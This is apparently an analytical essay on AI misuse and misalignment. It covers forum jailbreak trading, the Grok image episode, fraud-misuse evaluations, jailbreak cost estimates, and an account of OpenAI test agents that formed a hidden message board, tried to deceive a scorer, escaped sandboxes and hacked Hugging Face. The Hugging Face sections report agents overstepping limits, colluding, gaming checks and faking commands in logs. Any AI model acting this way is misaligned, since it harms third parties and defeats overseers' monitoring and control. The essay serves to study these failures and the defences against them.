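Members of the forums where criminals trade tools and advice discuss every model they try, so these forums offer evidence that no provider has. Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched more than 100 million posts from such forums for discussion of AI. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

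Members were keen on AI from the start. They asked for access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without restrictions, and they swapped jailbreaks for ChatGPT and its competitors. The early jailbreaks often worked. After late 2024 members grew frustrated, because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many thought that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter restrictions. Others moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the copy. Those models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results.

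Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails are "both useful and effective in increasing the friction" for beginners who want to use AI for cybercrime at scale. The finding is more credible because they are critics of the AI industry's claims about its own products, and they admit that it may seem counter-intuitive coming from them.

The same threads give reason to doubt that the friction prevented many crimes, because beginners who got hold of unrestricted chatbots hardly ever described succeeding with them. They couldn't tell which part of the generated code was broken and didn't know how to ask for a fix, and they already had ready-made scripts that worked. The apparent developers of one widely reported criminal chatbot said as they left the market that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

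That inference is limited because the unguarded models were weak. One ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was far behind the leading companies' products. Forum users couldn't try a leading 2025 model with its safeguards off, so their disappointment doesn't show how much such a model would have helped them.

Skilled members got more from AI, mostly as a faster way to do ordinary programming. They broke a project into generic steps and asked for help with each, as any software developer would, and didn't need a jailbreak. AI also helped with work that was already highly automated, such as running spam websites that game search engines, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Narayanan and Kapoor say a model can't refuse requests like these without refusing everyone. Members running fake accounts worried far less about refusals than about social media platforms detecting and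 banning their bots. To avoid this, they introduced the bots slowly and by hand, so they lost time to the platforms' defences rather than the model's.

Members of underground forums sell accounts for the main chatbots and ask for ways around AI companies' bans, as they used to do for social media. *AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, describes a trade in keys to AI services and members who still need basic help setting them up. There would be no market for replacement accounts if bans did nothing, but that market also lets an attacker with some money get back in.

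Hughes and colleagues studied small-scale cybercriminals, so their findings are weak evidence about state agencies or organised crime groups. People who have found a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that anyone who could show a reliable method would gain customers and status, and that members did talk openly in the few areas where AI was making a difference. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the following half-year. Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks and may have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, but it found that criminals used AI mainly to speed up routine work and adopted fully autonomous hacking less than expected.

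This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but the two cover different people and mostly different months. Anthropic picked out its most striking cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), for example, describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Such a case can occur even if thousands of forum members made no progress. The forum data also stop in December 2025, the first month covered by Anthropic's latest report, and models improved a great deal in between. The forum study is better evidence about the typical small criminal up to that point, while Anthropic's cases better show what an exceptional one can now do.

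### Grok before and after restrictions

The nearest case to a natural experiment, in which a product lacks a safeguard and then acquires it, is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Hughes and colleagues note that xAI had promoted the image generator as allowing sexualised content with very few restrictions. Users also made violent images of real people, and some people called for the whole platform to be banned.

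The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in the eleven days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not examine users' requests, so the estimate includes pictures of invented people and altered photographs of real ones.

In the second week of January, X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok on photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests. Reuters also found that Grok's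 public account on X was producing far fewer such images than before.

The first figure estimates how many images all users made, and the second is the success rate of a few reporters who were trying hard, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of images the restrictions prevented. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts that could be partly chance. The volume of public images fell much more, and it had depended on the feature being free, quick and visible to everyone.

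The Grok case is still some of the best evidence that refusals do more than send people elsewhere. Anyone who wanted such a picture could already have made one with a free image model. Nobody knows how many people did, since the use of private copies isn't tracked. But the burst of images after Grok made it effortless suggests that many users would not have gone to even modest trouble. A refusal on X would probably have stopped them, as it seems to have stopped users of the chatbots that did refuse. It would not have stopped someone determined to humiliate a particular woman, who could have used a free model instead.

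xAI's paywall restricted access to the model, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company also retrained it. Any measure that reduced the number of images helped the women in the photographs, whether it changed the model or restricted access.

### Testing the answers

Testers can imitate attackers without hurting anyone and repeat their attacks under controlled conditions. But they measure only the model's answers, so someone still has to work out what those answers would have led to.

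In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. The researchers work at the British government's AI Security Institute, and police and policy experts helped check the scenarios. Each test was a conversation of twelve prepared questions that followed a crime from planning to scaling up. Another language model graded all 20,088 answers on a scale from 1 to 6. For "actionability", a 1 meant a refusal or no answer, a 2 meant generic information, and a 4 meant material a criminal could use at once.

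Most answers (88.5%) scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Two of the models were open-weight and had been trained further to remove their refusals, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more. One was a version of Meta's Llama with only 8 billion parameters, yet it gave more usable help than most of the much larger models with their safeguards in place. It is very unlikely to be more capable than those models, so removing its refusals seems to explain the difference.

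The stated purpose also affected the scores. Answers to the identity theft questions averaged 1.17, close to refusal throughout, when the questions stated a criminal aim, and 1.89 when the same questions came with a respectable pretext. The pretext got the attacker more help, though the average answer still fell short of a working draft. Simple jailbreak instructions made no measurable difference.

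The result favours safeguards, within limits that Mai and colleagues acknowledge. They tried only low-effort jailbreaks that an ordinary criminal might use, and they expect better ones to get more help from the models. They had no comparison group using a search engine, so they relied on experts to judge what is easy to find. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests covered only text, though much of the fraud that people report as AI-enabled involves fake pictures or video. An answer that scores 2 also doesn't show that a crime was prevented. A competent romance scammer may need only generic advice and a friendly message, which a model will write for anybody.

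The non-profit research group FAR.AI measured how much work it takes to jailbreak more capable models for more harmful purposes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically recombined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

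| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for hacking alone |

Safeguards vary in strength among these models, which are of the same generation, and FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with a known defence. How brittle safeguards are therefore depends partly on the developer's choices. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that refusal training is extremely brittle, but not their argument that models lack the context needed to recognise misuse.

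The figures measure the effort of finding an attack with one toolkit. A criminal without that toolkit may need longer, while another may find a working jailbreak already posted on a forum. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and assumed a low-skilled attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even when testers find no jailbreak for a model, one may still exist. Fable 5 had been jailbroken for hacking only weeks earlier. The government restricted the model in June after that jailbreak, and Anthropic had to deal with it before the model could return.

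### Where refused attackers go

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends on the weakest leading model the attacker can access. By its figures, the $14,000 cost of bypassing Fable's safeguards does not protect anyone from an attacker who can get equally good help from Grok for $58.

Whether two models are "equally good" for an attacker depends on the task. The leaderboard ranks safeguards but doesn't measure how much each model could help an attacker once it complied. If only the best-guarded models can do a task, the attacker has to pay the price of getting past their safeguards. If an older open-weight model can do it, as with a phishing email, the price is close to zero for anyone able to run the model.

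Evidence from real attackers indicates that switching to another tool has drawbacks. Forum members who switched to offline models complained about them. Some users of Grok apparently never looked for another tool. The hackers in Anthropic's September report could have run an open model with no safeguards, but they stayed with Claude and tried to get past its defences or used other people's keys. This suggests that they valued the stronger model enough to risk a ban. However, Anthropic would not see those who left, so its cases can't show what share stayed.

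A refusal that pushes an attacker to a worse tool helps even if it doesn't stop him, because he then does less damage, takes longer or makes more mistakes. This benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A developer who knows that a jailbreak takes two weeks, or $14,000, still doesn't know how many attacks the safeguard prevents. In 2025 Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that red teams could measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is one way to relate them.

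Their model concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who attempt something that would do large-scale harm. An attempt means at least two weeks of work. The risk per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people persist before they give up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time t. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. The developer calculates R with and without its AI assistant, and the difference is the uplift the assistant provides.

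Experts estimate a, D and f, and tests of the unguarded assistant help them estimate how much faster a novice would succeed with it. The red team supplies the remaining piece. Its members try to get a set of harmful requests answered by the guarded assistant, and the developer records how long each request takes them. If t is the time a novice would need for his requests with an unguarded assistant, and E is the extra time he must spend on evasion to get the same answers, then

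p(guarded, t + E) = p(unguarded, t)

Safeguards, in other words, make the attacker reach the same point later, and many people will have given up by then.

Take an invented example in which 100 people make an attempt each year and evasion doubles the time they need.

| Gives up after | People | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
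| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 4% |

Without the assistant there would be 0.1 successful attacks a year. With an unguarded assistant there would be 2.8, and with a guarded one 0.7. The safeguards prevent about three quarters of the successful attacks the assistant would add, although each safeguard can be beaten. They stop all successful attacks by people who give up after a month and 60% of those by the most persistent attackers.

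A universal jailbreak changes the pattern, because the attacker has to find it only once. Suppose finding it takes a month, the assistant then answers everything, and three months with an unguarded assistant gives a 7% chance of success. People who quit after one month still get nothing, but those who persist for four months now succeed 7% of the time, and the total rises to one attack a year. This is why universal jailbreaks are measured separately from lucky single answers. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is less than half the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

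The developer in the example releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold. It keeps the red team working afterwards to update the estimate, and fixes or restricts the assistant within a month if the estimate is about to cross the threshold. In a simulation with the example's numbers, risk took three months to pass the threshold after all safeguards suddenly failed, because novices still needed time to do the work, so a month was quick enough. The calculation counts account bans as extra time, which a separate red team estimates by trying to open new accounts.

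This method suits slow, elaborate attacks. Clymer and colleagues say a safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to do serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question, so the method doesn't cover phishing. They also call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and the most important parameters come from expert judgement about attacks that have never happened.

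Two of its simplifications matter for whether safeguards work in practice. The number of attempts is fixed, so the model leaves out people who never try because they hear that an assistant is well guarded. It also assumes that novices keep sending the same requests to the same assistant. If a rival sells an equally capable assistant whose safeguards can be broken for $58, most novices will use that one, and there will be close to 2.8 attacks a year even without the developer's assistant. The developer's own uplift is then almost nothing, with or without safeguards. This correctly measures what its assistant adds, but it can lead to the same mistake that ten developers make when each reasons that its own refusal is pointless.

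### Casual and determined attackers

Safeguards very probably reduce misuse by casual attackers, who have little skill and will not spend long trying. Forum members found that jailbreaks stopped working within days, the number of public images fell after X restricted Grok, and scores in the fraud study were low. These findings come from different methods and agree. The conclusion applies to requests that break a rule, when no substitute is equally easy to use. It is weakest for the beginners in the forum study, who gained so little from unguarded models that there may have been few crimes for safeguards to prevent. It doesn't extend to spam websites or ordinary scam messages, because casual users got help with these without asking for anything forbidden.

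Skilled criminals who work for money are harder to stop. Refusals rarely block the generic programming help they find most useful, and they can replace a banned account for the price of a new one. The number of them a provider bans is a poor measure of how many are still working. Safeguards do seem to keep them on weaker models for the riskiest steps, and the evidence for this is Anthropic's report of no hacking on Fable during its first months.

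Determined attackers, such as state agencies, get past safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute says so in its summary of the fraud study, and adds that people can exploit weaker guardrails or hide their intent over several messages. For a group with GTG-1002's resources, $14,000 is a small expense and a month of searching for a jailbreak is a short delay. Refusals can slow such a group and force it to send many more requests, which gives monitoring systems more activity to detect. Anthropic found GTG-1002 through its activity on the service, and could then close its accounts and warn its victims.

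## What changes when the model acts on its own?

In most of the cases so far, a person wanted to do harm and a model helped. An AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. An agent is a model with tools. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for days without anyone watching. When it harms someone against its operator's wishes, the problem is misalignment, and the argument from missing context is much weaker.

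### What an agent can see

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that a person combines the steps of an attack outside the model, but an agent that does a whole job combines them itself. If the agent finds a stranger's password on a public web page and uses it to log in, its record contains both steps and its instructions, which never mentioned the stranger.

In misalignment, whether an action is acceptable usually depends on what the operator has allowed, which the operator wants the agent to know, whereas in misuse it depends on the user's purpose, which an attacker hides. Refusing unauthorized actions also blocks little that lawful users want, since hardly any customer wants an agent to break into someone else's server to complete a task. The sixth step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that refusing everyone would block too much legitimate use, therefore fails for most actions of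 this kind.

An agent can still lack facts, such as whether the owner of a server agreed to a security test. Prompt injections and other agents can give it instructions its operator never approved. An attacker can also divide a job among several agents.

Where the agent does have the facts, the outcome depends on its disposition, meaning how it tends to act across situations. The weights carry much of that disposition into every product that uses them, so one fault can appear in thousands of deployments on the same day, which safety engineers would call a common mode failure. If 1,000 employees each had a 1% chance of joining in when a colleague proposed something forbidden, and they decided independently, about ten would join. A thousand copies of one model would process the same proposal with the same weights, so their decisions wouldn't be independent and nearly all of them might join.

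### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, one of them OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined about 1,300 agents' records, including the reasoning text that the models produced before they acted. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

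OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

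Many of the test's 898 tasks may have no solution; OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them. On 8 July one agent concluded that the flaw it had to use could not reveal its flag. Its records showed other agents fetching packages from the same store, Artifactory, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the folder and replied with folder names of their own. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

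The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but inform the others. They turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, and they attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that didn't exist.

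On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's server disclose files, and in the afternoon another agent got the server to run its commands. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack, and about 700 took part overall. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

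Missing context explains little of this. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because it might help everyone on the board to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The context did matter in one way. Agents on the board received requests from other agents and may have treated these as instructions, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. A passage quoted beneath the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* comes from an agent that judged the uploads malicious and took no part.

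### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had begun in training. On 8 May an agent that needed files from the internet tried and failed to get out through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon did the same. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

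After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. It blocked the route they had used, started a fresh copy of the store and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the board or grasp its importance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who had done it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity in its systems.

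OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked, the two things most needed to divide the blame between the model and its surroundings. OpenAI's own account is the main source on both. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it could redact non-public information, and they had six days on its premises. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

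### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour and found that it had been rewarding something similar. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied the library and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, which the interface didn't allow. It used its browser's excessive privileges to take over the machine and change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both increased during one training run that contributed to the research model.

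Drawing the line in training is hard because developers also want agents that find shortcuts and persist. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on a task. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to end up on the message board. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed there.

This evidence shows that training put the fault in the weights. But how often a disposition shows also depends on the software and instructions around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure it should leave alone during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI also says that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged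 most of the dangerous ones. These are the company's own figures, and the hundredfold drop may be the best case. If they are roughly right, though, the same weights are far less dangerous in one setting than in another.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did.

### The models that came next

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were out of scope. Under the same conditions, the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, less than a quarter as often.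 The environment was simulated and the filters were off, so the figures don't predict how often customers would see one.

Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding a model for this reason treats its disposition as a property of the model itself. OpenAI could contain GPT-6.1 Astra in its own laboratory, but it couldn't know how well each customer would contain it.

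Newer models don't always behave worse. In Anthropic's test with a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but greater capability evidently doesn't make models consistently more or less inclined to leave a sandbox.

### Two faults and one break-in

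The Hugging Face incident required both a faulty disposition in the model and faulty containment. Containment here means everything outside an agent that keeps it within bounds, such as isolation, limited permissions and somebody who acts on alerts.

| | Containment sound | Containment faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Disposition sound** | An agent with an impossible task reports that it can't be done | An agent finds the route to Hugging Face open and declines to use it |
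| **Disposition faulty** | An agent tries to reach the internet and fails, as on 8 May | Agents break into Hugging Face |

Only the combination in the bottom right cell harms an outsider, and fixing either fault would have prevented the break-in. An alignment researcher can say that if the agents had followed their instructions, they would have left Hugging Face alone, whatever holes the sandbox had. A security engineer can say that a properly isolated test would have contained the agents, however hard they tried to cheat. Both are right, so neither fault can be singled out as the cause in this case.

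Another, easier remedy was to remove the tasks that no model had ever solved, which would have left most of the agents on the board with no reason to go there. But OpenAI could do that only after learning which tasks mattered, and large training runs always contain some broken ones.

"Sound" also means different things in each row and column. A sound disposition has to hold across nearly all the copies, because one agent's refusal made no difference while hundreds of others carried on. Sound containment has to cover every exit. OpenAI closed the exit it knew about on 5 and 6 July, but within days agents were leaving by another.

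### Which remedy carries over?

For the July test, then, the two remedies are equivalent. They differ in how well they work in other places and with better agents.

Take n as the number of tasks that agents carry out in one deployment, q as the chance per task that an agent attempts something its operator forbade, and c as the chance that containment fails to stop the attempt. The expected number of incidents over all deployments is

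N = Σ n × q × c

In this invented example, q is one in 10,000. A developer who improves the model lowers q everywhere the model is used, while someone who improves one sandbox lowers c only in that sandbox.

| Deployment | Tasks | Containment fails | Incidents now | Attempts halved (q) | Laboratory made perfect (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
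| Bank | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Small firms together | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | | | 50.2 | 25.1 | 50.1 |

When a model acts on its own, the best argument for treating safety as a property of the model is that nearly all the incidents happen at small firms. These firms have nobody to build a sandbox, so perfect containment in the laboratory gives them almost no protection.

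However, the table assumes that every deployer has to build its own containment. If the developer ships a good sandbox with the product, and small firms' failure rate drops to one in 20, the total falls to 5.2, which is far better than halving q. OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests such defaults can matter a lot. But they help only deployers who leave them on, and they don't help anyone who runs an open-weight model with their own software.

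Greater capability weakens containment more than it weakens disposition. Suppose a sandbox defeats 99.9% of attempts to get out. One attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but if a group of agents makes 1,000 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents share a message board, they can all use the method that worked. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet, but it found a flaw in Artifactory and got around them. The fact that containment held last year's model may therefore be little evidence that it will hold this year's. Also, q and c aren't independent, because a model that persistently tries to get around obstacles will find more of the flaws in its containment.

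A good disposition, if the model had one, would not weaken in this way, because an agent that doesn't try to escape has no use for being better at it. Disposition is harder to test than a sandbox, though. Engineers can attack a sandbox and see what fails, but a test of disposition covers only the situations somebody thought of, and OpenAI describes the July incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents all at once. Anthropic has also observed that its newest models more often suspect they are being tested, which makes good results even harder to trust.

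Monitoring falls between the two, because it looks for signs of a bad disposition but acts from outside the model. In July, the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning, and OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the records were not wholly reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 in which an agent had made one command appear in place of another, though these were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two statements may concern different logs, but neither report reconciles them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that it is getting harder to monitor models in this way, according to *AI #185*, a weekly newsletter on AI.

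### Kapoor and Narayanan after the incident

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treated AI as a tool that people could keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In September 2026, after the break-in, they published another essay that partly revises this view. They now distinguish agents whose operators mean no harm, as at OpenAI, from agents used by attackers, and they still want downstream defences against attackers.

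They consider alignment helpful but insufficient when the operator means well. They argue that a company's next dollar will do more good if spent on control, meaning measures outside the model, mainly because OpenAI hadn't used existing control methods that would have prevented the break-in. In the formula, halving q does as much good as halving c, so the money is better spent on whichever is cheaper to halve. If a company has left known precautions unused, that is c, and on the evidence from July they are right about OpenAI.

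That advantage shrinks as companies adopt those precautions. Once they have, lowering c further takes new research, and the comparison with alignment becomes much closer. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that control is solved. They want funding for better methods, for turning existing research into usable tools, and for changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They are cautiously optimistic that control can then keep up with more capable agents.

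They also list what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, rather than after it is widely deployed. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in a field such as hacking. The first mistake matters most here because their case for concentrating on deployment rested on the view that risks arise when someone deploys AI. The agents reached Hugging Face from a test meant to help OpenAI decide on safeguards before any deployment. A laboratory is also a deployment context, with users, tools and permissions, but no customer, regulator or downstream defender was involved in this one until the agents got out.

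They think events have supported their prediction that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless, giving society time to respond. The agents did little lasting damage and left plenty of traces. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. The disagreement is about whether later agents will be as bad at hiding. So far they have mostly tried to deceive automated scorers, not people. But society also can't respond to incidents that companies keep to themselves. *AI #185* refers to an earlier incident involving a wiki, which OpenAI had decided not to disclose, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions.

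### Security failure or new kind of failure?

Kapoor and Narayanan describe security practitioners as mostly unimpressed by the incident, which these practitioners blame on a company neglecting basic precautions. They don't consider an agent's escape from a badly isolated machine a great milestone. Much in OpenAI's timeline supports them. Many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one set of credentials for Artifactory, and its staff let the run continue on 27 June. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats OpenAI's report as evidence of significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and adds that the report leaves open which standards the industry should adopt.

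The agents also exploited previously unreported flaws, and hundreds of them shared what they learned within hours, which few security teams have had to plan for. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the incident the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm of 1988, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. The essay draws a calmer lesson from the comparison. The worm was a student's experiment that got out of hand and infected a tenth of the internet, and the scare led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks.

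Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and treats their behavior as learned tactics. The training records support the view that the tactics were learned. But misalignment as defined here requires only that a system act against the intent of the people running it, and a system can do that by using a learned tactic, without any volition.

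### Can control work without alignment?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress towards very capable AI, disputes six of the 2025 essay's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claim that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. It says the biggest disagreement is one of paradigm. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to end up so capable that any calculation about what it can't do becomes worthless.

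Containment is a calculation of that sort. A sandbox protects outsiders only as long as the agent inside can't find a way out. If the forecast is right, every sandbox eventually fails, and then only the agent's disposition protects outsiders. If progress is more gradual, engineers can strengthen the sandbox as agents improve. Much of the dispute therefore depends on a forecast about capability, which the July incident doesn't settle. Agents found a new exit within days of OpenAI's repairs, as the AI Futures Project might expect, but they did so in an environment that lacked known protections, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

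The AI Futures Project also argues in its reply that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, determine how fast a technology spreads, which matters for control even if progress is gradual. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and thinks most of this use bypassed hospital procedures. People who adopt chatbots this way will probably adopt agents similarly, on their own computers and with broad permissions. No institution will have contained those agents, so everyone else's safety will depend on the model's disposition and the developer's default settings.

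The objection is stronger against the 2025 position than against the revised one, which includes the claim that alignment helps. It also doesn't make control less valuable. Anyone who fears that developers will fail to align a very capable model has good reason to want limits on it in the meantime. Even an unreliable sandbox may reveal a bad disposition before the agent can do serious harm.

### Control as a policy choice

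A company that controls its agents more tightly gives up some speed and usefulness. OpenAI let test agents install packages because some of the work needed them, and it describes its controls as a balance between security and utility. After the break-in it removed Artifactory from that research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI had benefited from the looser control, while Hugging Face, which had no say in it, had to repair its systems. Without outside pressure, a company will tend to control its agents too loosely when it gets the benefits and others bear some of the damage.

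Kapoor and Narayanan would correct this by making AI companies liable for what their agents do and by setting standards for how the companies are run. They describe these standards as a way to slow the most advanced development to a pace that safety work can match. Outsiders then have to be able to find out what went wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies address the cause. A reader of the Hugging Face report on LessWrong proposed giving such investigators the powers of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

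Some of the choices are small. Under OpenAI's current procedure, staff should pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June the staff on call had a genuine alert and knew that the agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. If the current procedure had been in place and OpenAI had treated that alert as serious, it would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in.

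## What do computers, search engines and encryption teach about misuse?

People who want the main defences placed outside the model often cite older technologies that criminals misused and that their makers could not make safe. Those who want limits on models can cite other technologies that governments or manufacturers did restrict. Both sides argue that AI will turn out like an older technology because the two share some feature. This argument works only if the shared feature explains what happened in the older case.

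### Computers and electric motors

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that can't be misused to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things". Models and computers are both general-purpose. A computer runs whatever software its owner installs, so its maker can't remove the harmful uses and keep the rest.

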